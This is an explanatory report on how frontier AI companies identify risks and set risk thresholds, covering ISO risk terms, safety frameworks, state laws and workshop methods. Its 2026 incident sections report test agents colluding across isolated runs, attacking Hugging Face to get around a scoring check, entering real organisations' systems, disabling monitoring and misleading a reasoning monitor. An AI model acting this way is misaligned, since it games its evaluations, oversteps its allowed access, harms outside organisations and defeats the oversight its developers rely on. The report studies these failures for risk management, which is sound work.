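# How frontier AI companies identify risks and set risk thresholds

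## The basic ideas of risk management

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the trained programs at the core of products like ChatGPT and Claude. The abilities that make these models useful can also help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or defraud people. Each company therefore has to decide which harms to worry about, how likely and how bad each one is, and how much risk is too much. These are standard questions in risk management, a discipline that engineers and insurers developed long before AI and the source of much of the vocabulary used to debate AI risk.

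### Terms

The usual starting point is *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies. Most practitioners know it as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Safety engineers use a narrower sense. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the definition in a separate ISO guide on safety, where risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. The narrower sense suits AI better, so in this report risk means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

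A fraudster could use a model that writes persuasive messages to generate thousands of emails, each impersonating the recipient's bank, and some of the recipients would send money.

The *risk source*, or hazard, is anything that can give rise to the harm. Here, the sources include the model's skill at persuasion, its readiness to go along with a suspicious request, and the way the company sells access. A service that lets anyone with a credit card send a million requests overnight is a worse source of risk than the same model behind an identity check. An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, such as a payment to the fraudster. The *consequence* is the result of the event. In this case, someone loses their savings, and if it happens often enough, customers stop trusting genuine messages from their banks. *Severity* is how bad the consequence is. *Likelihood* is the chance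 of it happening, which ISO deliberately defines broadly enough to include both a measured frequency and an expert's opinion that something is "rare".

Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Suppose that, with nothing in their way, fraudsters would send one million of these messages a month, that one message in 10,000 brings in a payment, and that the average payment is $2,000:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $2,000 = $200,000 a month, from 100 victims

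This is the *inherent risk*, the risk before any safeguards. If the company adds a filter that blocks 80% of the fraudulent requests, the *residual risk* is the 20 remaining victims and the $40,000 they lose.

ISO's word for the filter is a *control*, and ISO warns that controls do not always have the effect people assumed. If fraudsters reword half of the blocked requests and get them through on the second try, the filter really stops 40% of the fraud. The residual risk is then 60 victims and $120,000, three times what the company believes it to be, although the inherent risk has not moved. So an estimate of residual risk is only as good as the evidence about the safeguards. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues consider that evidence severely limited, because many of the safeguards are new and some have no sustained record in real use. (Some of the victims would have fallen for an email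 that a human wrote. How much of the harm to put down to the model is a dispute of its own.)

### The five stages

Standards divide the risk management process differently, but most versions in the ISO 31000 tradition have five stages. The dollar figures below continue the example.

| Stage | Question | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What are we assessing, and how much risk will we accept? | The company decides to cover everyone who can reach the model, and sets a limit of $50,000 in losses a month |
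| Identification | What could go wrong, and how? | Staff list email fraud among the possible misuses and note who might commit it and by what route |
| Analysis | How likely is it, and how bad? | Testers and fraud experts estimate $200,000 a month without safeguards and $40,000 with the filter |
| Evaluation | Is that acceptable? | $40,000 is under the limit; $120,000 would not be |
| Mitigation | What would bring the risk down far enough? | A better filter, identity checks, a cap on bulk requests, or no release |

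ISO calls planning "scope, context and criteria", groups the middle three stages as "risk assessment", and calls the last stage "risk treatment". Treatment is broader than mitigation. For example, a company that insures itself against lawsuits from fraud victims has treated its risk in ISO's sense, even though the insurance doesn't make the victims any better off. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" to exclude such options.

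The limit is set during planning so that the company can't adjust it to fit the measured risk. A company that first measures its risk at $120,000 can then choose a limit of $150,000. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, puts this more mildly in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, saying that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc without limits set in advance.

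But ISO also describes the process as iterative, with new knowledge feeding back into every stage. A frontier AI company may not know enough at the start to set sensible objectives, and its analysis may give it good reason to change them. Outsiders, though, can't easily tell whether a company changed a limit because it learned something or because its model exceeded it. This is one reason ISO has recording and reporting run alongside the other stages.

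Risk identification produces a *risk set*, the full list of risks that a company commits to assessing and managing. The company keeps this list in a *risk register*, a written record that should also give the assumptions and methods behind each entry. A *risk threshold* is a limit, in terms of likelihood and severity, beyond which the company considers a risk unacceptable.

People often confuse identifying risks with setting risk thresholds, but the two fail in different ways. If a company lists only biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks, it has no threshold for fraud, so losses from fraud can grow to any size without triggering a review, however strict its other thresholds are. A company with a long list of risks but no thresholds will notice the fraud and perhaps measure it, but it will have no rule for what to do.

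California's frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by both its size and its kind. A model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The email fraud probably meets neither condition, even if its losses total more than $1 billion, because a human directs it and the losses are spread across many small incidents.

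### Frontier safety frameworks

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. It applies the company's own version of the five stages to a short list of very bad outcomes. Most frameworks define their limits as levels of model ability, as a proxy for risk.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. It defined a series of safety levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and implied that the company would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,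 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), while METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had yet to publish one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California made frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025, New York adopted a similar law, and the governor of Illinois signed a third on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models commit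 to a "Safety and Security Framework". Signing the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

In his prepared remarks for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called these policies a prototype for regulation and said they were not a substitute for it (Amodei, 2023). California's law stays close to that prototype. It requires large developers, meaning those with annual revenue over $500 million and a model above a set amount of training computation, to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, which the law does not set. A company's own choices therefore carry legal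 weight, which gives it a reason to choose limits it is sure it can keep.

From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether large developers comply. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The voluntary policies have kept changing. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause, arguing that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that the problem is real but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal obligations, so readers have to look at both to know what limits the company has set for itself.

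### Why frontier AI strains the older methods

Methods from aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry assume that a product has a specific intended use. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers examine each part of a system and ask what would happen if it departed from the design, such as if a pipe carried more flow than intended, less flow or none. This works because everyone agrees what the pipe is for. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to depart from. In the fraud example, the model writes a clear, persuasive email, as its developers intended, and the same skill could produce a charity's appeal or a dentist's reminder. The harm depends on who asked and why, which inspecting the model alone will not reveal.

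There are also few records of AI accidents. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour because they have the data and understand how aircraft fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, similar limits are hard to set for AI largely because such data is lacking and AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Public databases of AI incidents are of limited help because many rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention.

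The record is growing, though. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put California's law into practice, that risks which were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented. They mention models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Data is also scarcer for some risks than for others. Banks and police have counted fraud for decades, so an estimate for the running example could start from real losses. Nobody has a comparable count of pandemics started with a model's help, so analysts have to rely on experiments and judgement for that risk.

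Even a good record would soon be out of date. Amodei compared AI development to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, like a rocket boost. He argued that developers can predict steady improvement in general but not when a particular skill will appear. An AI model can also become more capable after its release without being changed, because customers connect it to better tools or give it more computing time and more attempts at a task than the testers did. A test result that was accurate in the laboratory then understates what the model can do.

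Downstream users, the firms and individuals who build on a model that someone else developed, complicate risk management further. Suppose a marketing company builds a mailing tool on the model and the fraudster is one of its customers. The developer sees requests for polite emails, the marketing company sees the mailing lists, and the bank sees the losses. None of them sees the whole chain, and it is unclear whose risk register should include the fraud. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility for them. Developers also often assess a model early, while many harms appear only after other people have built it into products that are widely used.

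Only some of the gaps in AI risk management come from the technology. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three types: questions without scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to apply what people already agree on. They place the question of how well safeguards work in the first type, and the question of where to draw the boundary around a model that thousands of other firms reuse in the second. They class the neglect of foreseeable misuse as a failure of application, and observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company could put email fraud on such a list, for example, without any new science.

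## How to list the risks a company's work creates

A company can't set a limit on a risk it hasn't identified. Ziosi and colleagues describe two ways to identify risks. Staff can start from other people's lists, or they can question experts and affected people without a fixed list.

### An inventory of activities

Either way, it helps to start by listing the company's activities. The email fraud in the running example comes from one activity, selling access to a finished model. At least five other activities can cause harm before a model is released, or even if it never is.

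| Activity | An example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to get high scores by cheating and keeps the habit |
| Evaluation | An agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) breaks into a real system during a test of its hacking skills |
| Internal use | An agent with staff-level access switches off the software that monitors it |
| Publishing research | Someone uses a published method to remove another model's safeguards |
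| Release | A customer uses the model for fraud |
| Storing model weights | Thieves copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without the company's filters |

The internal-use example resembles a real case. According to Boone (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

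A second list, of the people each activity could harm, exposes other gaps. Ziosi and colleagues point to an engineering standard for self-driving cars whose list includes taxicab unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers and pedestrians. For evaluation, the list has to include any organisation that a test machine can reach, and most of these have no dealings with the AI company.

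### Guided workshops

Engineers in the chemical and oil industries list risks one item at a time, in workshops led by a facilitator. In a hazard identification study, or HAZID, the facilitator reads out broad categories such as fire, human error or loss of power, and specialists say where each could arise. A HAZID is quick, and a team can do one before the details of a design are settled. But the specialists find few risks that the categories don't prompt, so an AI company would have to add categories of its own, such as "the model acts outside its task".

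In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask about departures from a design. The method suits the equipment around a general-purpose model better than the model itself. If the design of a test environment allows no internet connection, then "more" means some connection, and the team asks how one could come about and who would notice. HAZOP is slow and needs a detailed design. It also helps the team find departures from the design more readily than mistakes in it. If the designers connected the test machines to the internet on purpose, the team would not identify that connection as a problem by applying the guide word "more".

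The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, takes less work than a part-by-part method. The facilitator asks "what if" and "how could" questions about a whole activity. The group answers each one, notes the safeguards already in place, decides whether they are enough and assigns someone to follow up. SWIFT can find problems that fall between two teams or companies, which a part-by-part method tends to miss. However, the results depend heavily on who takes part. A group of only AI researchers may never ask what happens if a contractor misunderstands an instruction.

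### Three lines of a risk register

Suppose the inventory contains the item "agents are tested on cybersecurity tasks". The company gives each agent a practice network, built by a contractor, that belongs to an imaginary firm. The agent's job is to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A SWIFT group might ask:

- What if the practice network has an internet connection that nobody knows about?
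- What if the imaginary firm has the same name as a real one?
- What if a task has no solution?
- What if agents in separate tests find a way to communicate?
- What if an agent does something harmful on a Saturday night?

The answers go into the risk register. Besides assumptions and methods, Ziosi and colleagues want it to record any changes between versions, so that an auditor can trace how the list came about. Three lines might look like this:

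| Risk | Who could be harmed | Safeguard | Assumption to check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent enters a real organisation's systems through an unnoticed internet connection | The organisation, and people whose data it holds | The contractor isolates the practice network | The isolation works; staff try to get out from inside before each test | Head of test infrastructure |
| 2. An agent with an unsolvable task looks for a way to cheat outside the practice network | Outside organisations; the company itself, which gets a false score | Instructions on where the agent may act | Every task has a solution within those limits, and agents respect them | Head of evaluations |
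| 3. An agent acts outside its test and nobody notices for days | Anyone the agent can reach | Automatic alerts | Alerts go to a person who can stop the test at any hour | Head of security |

Each line would also include a date, a version number and the word "SWIFT". Likelihood and severity come later, in the analysis stage. The assumptions column is the most worth arguing about, as the example of the leaky email filter showed.

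The events of July 2026 suggested most of these questions, so the example can't prove that participants in a SWIFT workshop held in January would have asked them.

### Working backwards and part by part

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, recommends fishbone analysis as a simple way to give a brainstorming session some structure. The team starts with a risk and draws a diagram back to its sources by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?"

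A team can work backwards from a harm, such as an agent copying a stranger's customer records, by asking what could cause it. It could happen because the agent could reach the database, something led it to look there, and nobody stopped it. The team then takes one of these causes, such as what led the agent there, and asks what could have caused that. Perhaps the practice target did not respond and a real firm had the same name. Working backwards is good at showing that several activities can lead to the same harm, since a test agent, a stolen model and a paying customer could all produce this break-in. However, it can't identify a harm that nobody thought to start from.

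Frontier AI companies do something similar called threat modelling, which they borrowed from cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum describes analysts working in both directions, from a catastrophe back to the model and from the model's abilities forward to possible harms. They use expert surveys, workshops with biologists or security specialists, and tabletop exercises in which participants act out a crisis. The Forum defines threat modelling around "threat actors" who might exploit a model, and it observes that AI frameworks focus on misuse more than aviation does. An analyst who starts by asking who the attacker is will probably overlook a test that involves no attacker. Working forward from the model's abilities leaves some room for such cases, because the Forum has analysts consider how those abilities might "inadvertently lead to harm".

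In a failure mode analysis, engineers list the parts of a system and ask, for each part, how it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would know. In the cybersecurity test the parts would include the barrier around the network, the set of tasks, the scoring program and the alerts. The method is thorough about single weak points, especially silent ones. It is poor at combinations of failures, and it misses harm that occurs when every part works, as in the email fraud. (Fault trees and event trees link failures into sequences, but their main use is in estimating likelihood.)

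Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but modern AI models have no such components, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that an AI system can find failure paths that its designers did not map.

### Taxonomies and incident databases

A team can also check its list against other people's. A risk taxonomy sorts known risks into categories, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends using one, partly because other techniques can use the categories. The best-known collection for AI is the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at MIT compiled from dozens of earlier lists. It sorts several hundred risks by domain, such as misinformation or malicious use, and by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether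 the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

Checking a list of risks against a taxonomy takes little effort and can show a team what it has forgotten, but the taxonomy will have the same gaps as the literature it draws on. In the repository's first edition, only about one risk in ten arose before deployment, so a company that used it as a checklist would have found much less on testing and training than on products. Categories are also too broad to show a team what to check. For example, a team could read "AI system pursues its goals in conflict with human intentions" and not think to check a contractor's network settings.

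Incident databases list things that went wrong or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers press reports and uses AI to label them. The monitor labels the entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* a "hazard" rather than an "incident", on the ground that no harm had yet occurred, although the summary mentions recent cyber incidents inside the company. A search for incidents alone would miss this entry.

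A bigger problem is that press reports come only after someone notices an event and discloses it. Anthropic's earliest known break-in during a test dates from January 2026, and the company first disclosed incidents of this kind on 30 July. For half a year, other companies could not have learned about them from any public database. The Decoder reported after the first disclosures that METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and have the worst cases investigated, ideally by outsiders.

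### Going through the system's aspects

Wisakanto and colleagues object that most AI risk assessment is selective. Assessors test for the commonly cited dangers and don't state their assumptions about which risks matter. In the proposed alternative, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, the assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's features, or aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its *affordances* (what its surroundings let it do). For each aspect, the assessor looks for hazards and others close to them, then traces how they could lead to harm in society.

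In the cybersecurity test, one capability is finding flaws in software, one field of knowledge is how such tests are usually scored, and one affordance is a connection to a shared internal system. An assessor who considers these together could identify the risk that an agent interferes with its own scoring, which might not come up in a workshop about criminals and terrorists. The method is useful because it makes the assessor go through every aspect, including the dull ones. But someone still has to describe the affordances correctly. If the contractor and the company both wrongly believe that the network is sealed, the assessor will write "no internet access" and won't consider the risks that a connection creates.

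### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Two sets of incidents were hard tests of these methods. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began an experiment in which tens of thousands of agents worked on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

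The designers of the exercises had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents tried to get a passing score anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get around a check on whether they had solved the tasks honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on. METR had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but this was so much material that its staff relied heavily on AI tools to read it, and they say these tools are often unreliable.

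OpenAI learned of the attack about a week late. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In its report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to a faster response.

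The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor had left a connection open. In one exercise, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

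An open connection, a shared name, an unsolvable task and a late alert are all ordinary answers to "what if" questions, and the HAZOP guide word "more" would have led a team to the open connection. The cooperation among the agents would have been harder to predict. METR found that agents ran experiments to gather information for the group, even when this risked failing their own tasks. A team that asked about communication between agents might still have imagined only two of them sharing hints.

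Even a register written with hindsight can be too narrow. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Line 1 of the register above refers to an "unnoticed" connection, so it would not cover this case.

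The register's account of a risk's source can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew that explanation in September, after re-running one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to reasoning biased towards whatever allowed the model to continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. If the register listed only the network fault, the company would seal the network but not address the model's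 tendency to act recklessly.

### Did the published risk sets include evaluation?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online by May 2026, lists four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It covers severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. On a generous reading, the list covers what happened in July, because testing is part of development and loss of control includes a model "evading the controls" of its developer.

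The details suggest the opposite. The framework describes evaluation only as a way to measure risk, never as a source of it. Its entry on cyber offence mostly covers how a model could help malicious people. It mentions isolating models and restricting their outgoing connections, but as a protection against insider threats. The framework's assessment process applies to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones, and the model that led the attack was an internal prototype. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a companion policy, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability. At the level below, "High", it requires safeguards for deployment.

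OpenAI could answer that these documents deal with catastrophes. The framework's example of severe harm is on the scale of a catastrophe under California's law, and the attack on Hugging Face did not come close to that by any public account. This is a fair reason to limit the framework to severe harms, but a weaker reason to leave testing off the list of risks. Forlini notes that the same lapse could have let agents into a bank or a hospital, and a company that doesn't list testing as a source of risk has no reason to work out how bad a worse case would be.

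Anthropic came close to admitting a similar gap. It wrote in July that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it models such threats. The gap seems to be industry-wide. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' frameworks all draw on the same few domains, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A list organised by kind of harm can cover an event in principle without assigning anyone to inspect the activity that causes it.

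### California's claim that the harm was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI chose to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

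The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to make the company change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has since strengthened. He did not directly address foreseeability in the statement. If anything, his claim that every major lab has identified the problem makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, although a press statement is not a legal defence.

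Whether a company can foresee a harm depends on how precisely the harm is described. Hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 agents would attack a particular company to defeat a check that did not exist, but many people would have predicted that a model trained to break into computers might break into the wrong one. The more general description is enough for a risk register, since it already justifies checking the network and monitoring the tests. If OpenAI did know of dozens of earlier cases, as California alleges, it should have listed this risk, and the omission had little to do with a lack of imagination.

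### Why no list is provably complete

A company cannot show that its list of risks is complete, because nobody has a full list of the ways its work could cause harm. With each technique, people search using categories they already have, so when a workshop stops producing new entries, the participants may just have run out of ideas. New tools, customers and abilities also create risks that did not exist when the workshop met.

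Searching the past is easier because the records are finite, but incidents can still be missed. Anthropic's July review overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access, and so missed a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

A company can sometimes estimate how much it has missed. Software engineers do this for bugs, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams list risks separately. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's risks, so it probably caught about half of all the risks there are:

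30 ÷ (20/40) = 60 risks in total

Suppose two teams list a company's risks separately and find 50 between them. The overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many risks both teams missed, in this case about 10. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all risks are equally easy to find. Two teams of AI researchers who have read the same papers will overlap too much, so the estimate will be too low. An estimate of 10 missed risks is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but even an estimate of zero wouldn't show that the list is complete.

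A company can add a catch-all entry for risks its list would otherwise miss, such as "an agent harms outsiders by a route not listed here". In its first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from 2023, OpenAI set up a workstream to find what it called "unknown unknowns". OpenAI's four categories from 2026 contain no catch-all. People can't tell from a catch-all which part to fix, but it can still justify safeguards that work against many causes at once, such as a way to stop every running agent. Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest including an ample buffer in the risk estimate for dangers nobody has foreseen.

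Outside reviewers may ask questions that insiders don't. Preparing for their review can also help. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic found the set of runs it had missed. But the company usually decides what the reviewers see. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting its report, though it stands by the conclusions.

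Some risks will be left off the list, and companies use monitoring to try to catch them as they happen. In July, OpenAI's monitoring took about a week to catch one. Anthropic later tested several monitors on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor as well as the model.

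Finally, a company can revise the list on a schedule. OpenAI promises to reassess its framework at least once every 12 months and to take account of incidents elsewhere in the industry. A year can be too long to wait, because a previously unknown kind of incident can be documented at two companies within a month. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. A company could make that response routine by requiring itself to reopen the list whenever a competitor reports a new kind of incident. The list would then keep growing, so the company would also need rules for leaving risks out.

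## Deciding which risks belong on the list

Workshops and taxonomies give a company a long list of candidate risks. The company then has to decide which ones it will commit to managing and, most importantly, which to include in its frontier safety framework. Risks in the framework get thresholds, which can delay a model's release. If email fraud, in the running example, were left out of the framework, it could have an owner, a filter and an entry in the risk register for years without ever delaying a release.

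### The criteria companies use

The closest thing to an industry rule comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which describes four features of the risks that suit a frontier framework:

- The model adds to the risk, and is not just a similarly effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and large, meaning severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage.
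- There is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to reverse once something sets it off.

Email fraud has only some of these four features. The pathway is credible, and cheap automation may add something to what fraudsters could already do. But losses of $200,000 a month are far below tens of billions, and a bank that notices the fraud has time to warn its customers. A model that could guide untrained people through making a nerve agent would have all four, if the evidence that it could do so held up.

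The Forum says frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks that share these four features, but it does not require all four or say how to treat a risk that has only three. Most borderline cases probably depend on whether the risk is credible, which is also the feature with the least evidence. The Forum concedes that developers have little evidence about how extreme harm would occur, and that they have to account for realistic advances in AI without speculating too much.

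Careful companies can disagree about which risks to list. The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus forming on three domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, which includes automating AI research. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. Google went beyond these three in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to its list (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

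Anthropic chooses which risks to include mainly by severity. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI systems (ones that act against human intentions) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic considers other risks important too, but leaves them to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on its most central measures against the risks it prioritises most, and not expand it to cover every obligation the company has.

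That is sensible for a document that staff have to apply to each new model, but the other policies serve a different purpose. A usage policy can forbid fraud, and the company can close the accounts of people who commit it. But the policy does little about harm from uses it permits, such as an employer lawfully replacing its staff with AI. A rule for customers also doesn't, by itself, set a level of total harm at which the company would withhold a model.

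### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

California's SB 53 counts only "foreseeable and material" risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out an attack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. The law excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

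In some cases, how a harm happens matters more than its size. Suppose a gang uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's network, then chooses the target and directs the attack itself, and 60 patients die in the resulting outage. The deaths exceed the limit of 50, but the attack probably falls outside the definition because people directed it. If the model had attacked the hospital without meaningful supervision, the same deaths would count.

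New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now uses the same term with the same figures, routes and exclusions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally used "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced that definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

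Another law firm's summary, Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, describes the final law as narrower than the version that passed in June 2025. The definition itself is broader in some ways, because it requires about half as many victims and adds evading control as a way the harm can come about. However, all the victims must now come from a single incident.

The word "catastrophic" therefore covers very different amounts of harm. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, in which a catastrophic event causes more than 1,000 deaths or at least tens of billions of pounds in damage. An attack that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under the two state laws but would not be under the British definition. Anthropic says it uses the word in its plain meaning, not in any legal one. When a company reports that a model poses little catastrophic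 risk, readers need to know which definition it used.

### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the firms that build products on a model. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in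 the California and New York laws.

This definition is too abstract to use as a checklist. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted, turns it into a procedure for the companies that sign:

1. The company lists risks that its model could create, starting from the five kinds of harm in the Act. It has to draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health and concentration of power. It also has to consider serious incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.
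2. It analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential, and they come straight from the legal definition. Six others, including speed and difficulty of reversal, contribute to the decision. The possible sources include a model's abilities, its tendencies and the tools it can reach.
3. It decides which candidates are systemic risks of this particular model.
4. It adds four risks that the Code specifies, whatever the earlier steps produced: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

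The company then writes scenarios of how each risk on the list could come about.

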